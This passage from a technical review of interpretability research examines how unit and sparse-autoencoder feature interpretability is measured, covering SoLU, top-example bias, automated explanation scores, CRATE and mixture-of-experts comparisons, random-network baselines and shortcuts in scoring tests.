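The raters also disagreed about the size of the effect. Two found about 40% of baseline units interpretable and about 60% of SoLU units. The third found about 20% and 60%, a gain twice as large. Conversations after the ratings revealed that this rater had used a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues mention that the effect may be larger under a stricter definition, but hesitate to conclude much from one rater.

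The stricter rater's larger gain could also partly reflect how well SoLU hides weak responses. SoLU shrinks small activations before the rater sees them, so a rater who counts small activations against a unit will reject more baseline units than a more lenient rater would, but few additional SoLU units. Whether hiding weak responses is an improvement depends on whether the network still uses them.

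### How features can survive in small activations

The extra LayerNorm lets the network use weak activations. Suppose a layer has four units and receives (4, 4, 0, 0) for one token and (1, 1, 0, 0) for another. SoLU turns these into about (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0), so the second response is about a fifth as strong. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the next part of the network receives (1, 1, −1, −1) for both tokens, although a rater would see one strong response and one weak one.

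The same property cancels part of SoLU itself. Softmax divides every unit in the layer by the same sum, and LayerNorm ignores any common factor, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

The division therefore affects only the activations that people inspect, and leaves the network's output unchanged. The exponential still increases the ratio between a 4 and a 1 from four to about eighty, so large values dominate small ones within a token. But the division also affects how a unit's activations compare across tokens, because it is largest where the unit's activation exceeds those in the rest of the layer. It can therefore change which 20 passages a rater sees. Some of the gain could come from this cleaner selection of passages, even if the units do the same work as before.

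Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Some features align with single neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm then scales up the activations that SoLU had suppressed.

To look for this second tier, the researchers collected passages at many levels of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. For units that had seemed interpretable, many more passages after the LayerNorm didn't fit the apparent rule, especially at low activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a unit that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when describing body parts. He found much more unrelated text among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. He wasn't blinded and studied only one unit, so the result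 is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect if features remain in small activations.

The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand units they had made no progress on before, especially in early layers. But they thought the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary transformer, and that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood all the features. Barez and colleagues see this as a sign that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, and as a reason to constrain the whole network instead.

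*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, reports that suppressing small activations completely did not solve the problem. Individual units were still polysemantic in models trained so that only one unit could be active at a time, even though this constraint makes superposition impossible.

They explain this with a model with a single unit, which is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines the next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token.

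If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. In the other three quarters of cases, three tokens remain equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, two tokens remain equally likely in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic under its usual training loss. The toy model explains this incentive, but the general conclusion also rests on their experiments, which they describe only briefly.

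### Why clean top examples became a poor guide

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the SoLU paper that a unit's top examples show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped that monosemanticity at strong activations would be a good indication of monosemanticity in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for architectural experiments that aim at monosemantic models.

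Their doubts are strongest for models designed to have clean top activations. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to music and dates. Its top passages will include both, so a rater will reject it. If a new activation function reduces its response to dates to a third, its top passages will all be about music, and the unit will pass. But it still represents both features, and a later LayerNorm can restore the weaker response when no stronger one is present.

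In an ordinary network, nothing in particular pushes a unit's unrelated responses into its weak activations, so clean top examples are at least some evidence about the rest of its activations. SoLU does push unrelated responses into the weak activations. A researcher who tried many activation functions and kept the one with the best ratings would also tend to select the one that was best at moving unrelated responses to where raters don't see them.

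Top examples show only a unit's strongest activations. Weak activations are far more common, and in the vision network that Oikarinen and Weng ablated, the strongest activations accounted for only a small part of a unit's total effect. A possible defence of top examples comes from Bricken and colleagues, who argue that strong activations are the most important to interpret correctly in a one-layer transformer because a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. This defence is even weaker for SoLU models, because LayerNorm can turn a small activation into a large one.

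### A unit whose meaning changes with the dataset

Top examples also depend on the text they are selected from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for the language model BERT a year before the SoLU paper. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a convincing explanation for the unit.

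To see how common this was, they took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, some the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all the units), and some random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
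|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns in top sentences were much more common than expected by chance, but no more common for units than for random directions. The annotated units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. A few unusual sentences were among the top examples for many units, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

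The annotators contributed to the problem too. The most generous found 1.6 patterns per set on average and the strictest 0.56.

Some patterns did hold across datasets. The researchers counted how often each common token appeared as a unit's activation increased. The token's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30% of unit-token pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. Some directions therefore do have a consistent meaning, but far fewer than a search of one dataset would suggest.

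These results don't transfer directly to SoLU. The BERT units were coordinates of the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture singles out the axes, so they unsurprisingly did no better than random directions. SoLU's units belong to feedforward layers, where single units are more likely to be meaningful. The SoLU raters also used a stricter threshold of 80%. The patterns that the BERT annotators found covered an average of 6.8 of a unit's top ten sentences, which would usually fall short of that threshold.

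The SoLU experiment had no control with random passages or random directions, so nobody knows how many of the 35% of baseline units that passed did so by chance. Chance patterns would raise both shares without creating a gain if they were equally common in both kinds of model, but they may not have been, since SoLU can change which passages a rater sees.

### Sampling the whole range

Using more varied text helps when datasets are too narrow. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies units that promote a particular next token, draws its examples from the Pile, a large collection of different text datasets. The researchers check that each set of top examples includes text from at least two of these datasets.

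Another safeguard is to check how a unit affects the model's output. Elhage and colleagues found a unit in a one-layer SoLU model that seemed to respond to base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights made random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, which supports the explanation without relying on the top examples.

Neither check shows what a unit does when it is weakly active. Researchers have to sample weak activations too, and Bricken and colleagues did so to avoid this weakness in their group's earlier work. They divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from each. One of the researchers, working blind, scored each interval against an overall explanation, considering how confident and specific the explanation was and how well it fitted both the activations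 and the effect on the output.

They applied this to an ordinary one-layer transformer with 512 feedforward units and to features from an SAE trained on those units. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 units and features. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for an SAE feature scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In the SoLU experiment, by contrast, about 35% of ordinary units had passed. The models and scoring rules differ, so this comparison doesn't measure top-example bias, but such a bias would produce a large difference like this one.

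Even the SAE features were less specific at low activations. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. When the feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. A rater who looked only at its top examples would have had no reason to think it responded to anything else.

Other researchers have also moved beyond top examples. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts and fit the weights to all its activations. One unit they examined responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of birds at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes ten passages from the bottom, middle and top of a unit's activation range for each concept. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts within polysemantic units, still begins with a unit's strongest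 activations, although a user can include weaker ones by collecting more examples.

Sampling the whole range takes much more work, because a rater may have to judge 11 intervals for each unit instead of one set of top passages. Bricken and colleagues could score only a small sample by hand and used a language model to rate the rest.

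## Can a language model do the rating?

To rate the units they could not score by hand, Bricken and colleagues adapted a method that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. One language model describes a unit, and another tests the description by using it to predict the unit's activations. Researchers now also use the resulting score, called the explanation score, to compare architectures.

### From a description to a score

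Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored each unit in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts in which the unit is active, along with its activation on each token, and writes a short description.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the description and a set of excerpts without the activations, and predicts the unit's activation on every token.
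3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations, taken over the tokens of all the excerpts together.

If a is the true activation on a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Perfect predictions give an r of 1, and uninformative ones give an r of about 0. The predictions only need to have the right pattern, because multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant leaves r unchanged.

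Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2. The top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 42 + 4 + 0 = 52 and the bottom is √(48 × 62), or about 54.6, so the score is 0.95. The simulator missed the weaker activation and predicted one that didn't exist, but this lowered the score only slightly because the strong activation contributes 42 of the 52. A description that captured only the weaker activation, giving predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, would score exactly 0.

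The score is exactly 0 only because 2 happens to be the average activation in such a short example. With another 95 inactive tokens, that description would score 0.23, while one that captured only the strong activation would score 0.97. An activation's weight in the score is roughly proportional to its square, so an activation of 2 counts a sixteenth as much as one of 8. Unless the excerpts contain far more weak activations than strong ones, the score mostly measures how well the description fits the strong ones, much as the human ratings of SoLU units do.

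Bills and colleagues scored all 307,200 feedforward units in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a 2019 language model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 units, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained units were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and more capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher. A unit with a low score may therefore have a simple description that GPT-4 missed.

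The researchers also changed the network they were explaining. They trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, and the scores improved. As with SoLU, some of that improvement could come from hiding weak activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) raised the scores of ordinary units without altering the network, by counting only the most active units on each token. A sparse activation function does something similar inside the network, so its units might score higher for the same reason.

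### Which excerpts the simulator reads

Top-and-random scoring mixes the excerpts where the unit activates most strongly with excerpts chosen at random. Random-only scoring leaves out the top excerpts, so it better reflects the text a model normally processes.

Random-only scoring works poorly for units that are rarely active, as many are. If a unit is active on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have a 97% chance of containing no activation, which leaves the simulator with nothing to predict. Adding top excerpts solves this but brings back a weakness of the SoLU ratings, because few excerpts fit an overly broad description without activating the unit. Bai and Ma (2024) warn in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* that top-and-random scoring tends to accept such descriptions.

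A simulator can also score fairly well on this test just by identifying the excerpts in which the unit is active. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a simple rule on 400 GPT-2 XL units. The rule ignores the description and predicts activity throughout the five top excerpts and none elsewhere. It scored 0.227, while the GPT-4 predictions that OpenAI had released scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which biases its score upward, and the rule uses the identity of the top excerpts, which a simulator isn't given. Still, a score of 0.2 on this test is weak evidence that a description identifies the tokens that activate a unit.

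### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model reads the description and a whole excerpt, and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the unit is active on those tokens. The researchers estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-weight Llama model would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

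Detection and fuzzing can give different results. Suppose a unit responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its description is just "the word bank". The model will recognise the correctly marked tokens in a fuzzing test, but in a detection test it will also accept passages about financial banks. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, because a description that scores much higher on fuzzing than on detection probably identifies the right tokens but not the right context.

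They also compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the excerpts. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three clearly track human judgement, but 81 descriptions are too few to say confidently which tracks it best.

Detection and fuzzing scores are usually accuracies or similar measures, for which guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor for detection but high for simulation. The test also needs enough excerpts where the unit is active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a random sample may contain none for a rarely active feature, and then the test can't assess the feature's description. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this by using ten active and ten silent excerpts for each unit (its scores are discussed in "What must be held equal, and what does the gain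 cost?").

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test when a unit is active, not what it does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. A redesigned network could score badly even if it had many units like this, which are easy to understand by their effects. A unit can also score well without being well understood. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL units and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

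A network's score is normally an average that gives every unit equal weight. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang studied, the features responsible for the largest share of activation were systematically less interpretable than the others, so an equal average made the dictionaries look better than the features that mattered most. Other problems concern the scoring itself, such as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) finding that SAEs trained on random networks often score like those trained on real ones. (The section "Do automated scores separate learned features from artefacts?" covers these.)

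### CRATE against GPT-2

Bai and Ma used simulation scores to compare GPT-2 with CRATE, a transformer-like architecture with sparse coding built into every layer. Researchers train an SAE on a finished network, whereas CRATE finds sparse features as part of its own computation. In place of the usual feedforward layer, it has a matrix D whose columns are directions, and it looks for a list of non-negative amounts A such that DA is close to the incoming vector Z. It starts with A = 0 and applies the following update twice:

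A ← ReLU(A − ηDᵀ(DA − Z) − ηλ)

The term with Dᵀ adjusts A to reduce the difference between DA and Z. The last term subtracts a small constant from every entry, so ReLU zeroes the entries that contribute little. The layer then outputs DA. The entries of A are the units that Bai and Ma scored.

They trained both architectures at five depths on the same data. Both had 512 units per layer in the three smallest models and 3,072 in the two largest. CRATE has fewer weights because it uses D both to enter and to leave the layer, and has one input matrix per attention head instead of three. At 12 layers, CRATE has 81 million weights and GPT-2 has 124 million.

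A Mistral model with 7 billion weights wrote the descriptions, and a Llama model of the same size simulated the units. Bai and Ma used top-and-random scoring, random-only scoring, and a version of Bricken and colleagues' method, with excerpts of only eight tokens taken from across the activation range. The table gives the average scores, with CRATE first in each cell. The averages for the deeper models leave out the final layer.

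| Layers | Top-and-random (CRATE / GPT-2) | Random-only (CRATE / GPT-2) | Short excerpts (CRATE / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 / 0.088 | 0.048 / 0.089 | 0.101 / 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.081 / 0.042 | 0.070 / 0.020 | 0.114 / 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.091 / 0.036 | 0.084 / 0.014 | 0.112 / 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.080 / 0.054 | 0.064 / 0.031 | 0.104 / 0.085 |
| 12 | 0.068 / 0.063 | 0.051 / 0.027 | 0.089 / 0.087 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 on every variant from two layers up, but GPT-2 scored clearly higher at one layer. Bai and Ma highlight a relative improvement of up to 103%, which is the rise from 0.031 to 0.064 at six layers. Percentages are misleading when scores are this close to zero. By the same calculation, the three-layer model improved by over 500%. Even the highest average in the table is a correlation of only 0.142, which means the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in a unit's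 activations. Most units in both architectures remained largely unexplained, at least by these two small models.

At 12 layers, only the random-only scores still differ much. Bai and Ma argue that CRATE has a larger advantage on this variant because its units stay inactive on irrelevant text. But the CRATE units they scored were active more often than GPT-2's, despite CRATE's sparse design. Random excerpts would then contain more CRATE activations to predict, which could explain part of the gap.

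CRATE's advantage also varies between layers and between simulators. In the six-layer models, GPT-2 scored higher in the first and last layers, and CRATE scored higher in the four between them. Including the last layer in the top-and-random average would reduce the gap from 0.026 to 0.019. When Bai and Ma replaced the simulator with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the top-and-random gap almost disappeared in the two-layer models, where CRATE averaged 0.073 and GPT-2 0.071. It fell from 0.046 to 0.016 in the three-layer models and stayed about the same in the six-layer models. The choice of simulator therefore affects the size of the lead but not which architecture leads, although Bai and Ma conclude that it doesn't affect the comparison.

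Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on the three smallest GPT-2 models. On top-and-random scoring at three layers, the SAEs raised GPT-2's average score from 0.036 to 0.064, still below CRATE's 0.091. On short excerpts, GPT-2 with an SAE beat CRATE. The SAE added 0.381 to GPT-2's score, while CRATE's largest advantage over plain GPT-2 was 0.020. Nearly 99% of the SAE's activations were zero. Bai and Ma think this makes its features hard to predict in long excerpts, and they say short excerpts favour sparse activations. Whether CRATE or an SAE scores as more interpretable therefore depends largely on the excerpts.

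CRATE predicted text less well than GPT-2 at every size. With one, two and three layers, its losses were 4.06, 3.55 and 3.46, compared with 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11 for GPT-2, so the three-layer CRATE was worse than the two-layer GPT-2. Bai and Ma checked whether poor performance could itself explain CRATE's higher interpretability scores by testing a CRATE model halfway through training. It scored lower than the finished model, so being worse at predicting text doesn't automatically raise the scores. They also point out that the 12-layer CRATE scored between 0.004 and 0.020 higher than the six-layer GPT-2, which has almost exactly the same number of weights.

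Neither check compares the architectures at equal loss. The two-layer CRATE's loss is about halfway between those of the one-layer and two-layer GPT-2, so the midpoint of those two models' scores roughly estimates how a GPT-2 with CRATE's loss would score. That midpoint is 0.065 for top-and-random, 0.054 for random-only and 0.122 for short excerpts, while CRATE scored 0.081, 0.070 and 0.114. Scores may not change smoothly with loss, but on this estimate CRATE loses more than half of its advantage on the first two variants and falls behind on the third.

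### Mixture-of-experts models

More recent comparisons have focused on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feedforward layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that this is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most units are zero. For example, with eight experts of 1,000 units each and two active per token, the layer has 8,000 units, of which at least 6,000 are zero for any given token.

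Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside each expert, and its router favours the experts with the lowest estimated number of active units. They report that it predicted text better than GPT-2 and was more interpretable than GPT-2 with an SAE. If so, MoE-X avoids CRATE's loss of performance, although it must store the weights of all its experts, including those it isn't using.

Yang and colleagues had first tested the value of width and sparsity on chess, where a program can determine the state of the board, so they didn't need a language model as a judge. They trained eight-layer transformers on game records. For each property of the board, they found the unit that best indicated it and calculated its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the fraction of the unit's activations that are correct with the fraction of the property's instances it detects. The average was 0.53 for a network with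 feedforward layers 16 times as wide as its residual stream. A network with the usual factor of four, plus an SAE that brought it to a similar total number of weights, averaged 0.45. Sparser activations usually helped too, though the sparsest networks weren't always the best.

As with unique detectors in vision models, a wider layer has an advantage on this test because it offers more candidates for each property. The wide network had 8,192 units per layer and the SAE had 4,096 features, so some of the difference may come from choosing the best of a larger set.

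*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores descriptions of whole experts in three existing mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 6% of its experts for each token, had the highest average F1, often above 0.9, and models with less sparse routing scored lower. The models also differ in developer, size and training data, so their ranking can't show that sparser routing caused the higher scores.

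## Do automated scores separate learned features from artefacts?

An explanation score could reflect the text, the SAE, or the test setup as well as the network, though the comparisons in the previous section treat it as a fact about the network. Several groups have checked this by removing one factor at a time, such as the network's training or the description itself, and measuring how far the score falls.

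### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took away the training. (They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

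- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully re-randomized:** random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- **Re-randomized except for embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.
- **Step 0:** the weights the model had before training began.
- **Control:** the trained model, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector at the input, so the same word never looks the same twice.

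A Llama model with 70 billion weights described 100 features from each SAE. In the fuzzing test, it then judged whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the description. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

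In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a word like "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

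They also speculate that larger models scored higher because their SAEs were larger and had more specific features. One of their checks doesn't fit this well. On the one-billion-weight model, SAEs with one thirty-second as many features, and fewer of them active at a time, had similar explanation scores, even though they reconstructed the activations clearly less well.

### How token identity survives random weights

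The control suggests that a random network's scores come from its token embeddings. Every occurrence of "papers" still starts from the same vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the network as each layer adds other vectors to it. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active on "papers", and a language model can easily describe it. When each occurrence gets a different vector, the SAE has no consistent pattern to learn, and the score drops to chance.

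Random weights can also preserve a sparse code. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, mostly zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features in z are unchanged and only their directions differ, so an SAE may be able to find them again. A real network is also nonlinear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a random two-layer network kept this sparse structure and may have added to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in random transformers.

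The example features from the random models fit this account. In the step-0 model, one feature is active on "trainers", another on "papers" and a third on "Fest". The trained model has some features like these too, but also some that seem to depend on context. The top examples for one of them are the word "Development" in the names of economic development bodies.

To measure this difference, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a given token, the entropy is

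H = −Σ p ln p

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models but not in the random models, where it tended to be lower. The control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high explanation score, meaning they respond to many different tokens but still fit one description.

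Heap and colleagues raise a possible defence of SAEs, which is that a random network does compute something simple and the SAE describes it correctly. They don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks learn. But even if the descriptions are accurate, an average score can't show that the network learned the features they describe. A redesigned architecture could have the same problem if its design happens to give individual tokens their own units.

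### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They built three restricted versions. The first has a decoder fixed at random directions. The second has random encoder weights and learns only its activation thresholds and decoder. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move only slightly from their random starting points.

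They first tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with all features equally common. Three of the four kinds of SAE they trained explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three found only 3. The fourth kind recovered 99.9% of the features, but only 43% in a more realistic setting where some features were much rarer than others.

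Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they compared the restricted SAEs with fully trained ones. The table shows results for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can, for example, change the country given for Paris in the model's output to Japan without changing the language given for its people.

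| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the explanation score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and then predicted which of 100 passages would activate each feature. Half of the passages did. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

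No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues comes close to fully trained SAEs on every measure. Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on picking the best baseline for each measure. With three training runs per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

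The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a random starting point has essentially no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature, but a decoder can still learn a lot by moving part of the way. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, but that limit still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature that started at right angles.

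The decoder matters even less for explanation scores, because they are based on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trainable encoder, so the random encoder is the most relevant baseline here. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The explanation score seems to depend on whether the encoder has learned anything, but it hardly depends on whether the feature directions are right.

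Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that SAE features are meaningful in groups rather than one at a time. They repeated the probing test with the five best features for each concept and found gaps of only 3 to 8%. For the SAEs in the table, accuracy was 0.85 for the fully trained version and 0.80 for the best baseline. The baseline therefore made about a third more errors, so the result does not rule out the objection. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

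### How much the procedure changes the score

A score that reflects learning may still depend more on the test procedure than on the thing tested. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) separately varied five parts of the procedure, using four text corpora, five random draws of active passages, two models to write the descriptions, three paraphrases of each description and three SAE designs. They tested up to about 270 features per condition in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model.

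The table gives the percentage of variance each part accounts for, with Pythia first in each cell. Purity measures whether the passages that most activate a feature express the described concept.

| Measure | Corpus | Draw | Describing model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
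| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The design of the SAE accounts for at most 15%, and usually almost nothing. These percentages leave out stable differences between features, and they are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination. The three SAE designs may also produce similarly interpretable features, in which case a good measure should give them similar scores. The results therefore don't show that explanation scores would miss a large difference between two architectures, but they do show that a small difference between scores from two separate papers means very little.

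For one feature, five draws of passages led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

Random errors in individual features matter less when researchers compare averages, because averaging tends to cancel them out. But average simulation scores were unstable, although van der Ben and colleagues describe the averages as mostly stable. On Pythia, the simulation average over about 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and 0.08 in another. A change this large must come from something that affects many features together, so testing more features wouldn't remove it. The detection averages for the same two draws were 0.63 and 0.62.

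Fuzzing scores changed substantially when only the wording of a description changed. This raises a doubt about Heap and colleagues' main result, which relied on fuzzing. But noise alone is unlikely to explain why trained and random networks scored alike, because fuzzing clearly separated both from the control.

Rankings of individual features were even less stable than averages. The researchers ranked features by simulation score on each of two general web corpora, and the two top-ten lists overlapped less than random lists would. They recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting how well the results agree.

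### Answers hidden in the test

A language model could also pass the test without using the description. Chen found one such shortcut for simulation, mentioned in the previous section, by checking which excerpts OpenAI's data listed first. He found a stronger one in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their descriptions.

For 500 features from a small GPT-2 model, the site had cut a 17-token window around each strong activation. In 91% of the active examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token, so that token usually had a mark. In the inactive examples, the marks were almost never in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.979. The language models given the test reached 0.838.

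This comparison is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in inactive examples were at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and its lead would no longer be statistically significant. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, doesn't depend on their positions and scored 0.969. Inactive examples had an average of 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. On newer tests for a Gemma model, with longer windows, the middle-token rule scored only 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981.

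These rules show that the shortcuts exist, not that language models use them. In the few examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models usually gave the right one. Heap and colleagues' control also suggests that shortcuts didn't produce their scores. They presumably built the control's test examples in the same way, so a model relying on how the examples were built should have scored above chance.

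Chen also compared scores on the stored windows with scores on windows cut at random positions from ordinary text. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options. Its average simulation score fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones, but the ranking of the 49 features stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.73. The two sets of windows also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive text, so the shortcut may not account for the whole fall. Jev was clearly using the descriptions, because its score on the new windows dropped to 0.013 when Chen paired features with the wrong ones. The same was true of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, whose score on those windows dropped from 0.194 to 0.019.

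Leaving the description blank is a less reliable way to check whether a score depends on it. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from the stored windows and their descriptions. The same kind of model trained without descriptions reached 83% of the first model's score, but the first model kept only 12% of its score when the descriptions were blank. It had never seen a blank description in training, so it probably failed because the input was unfamiliar.

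### Descriptions as claims about a unit

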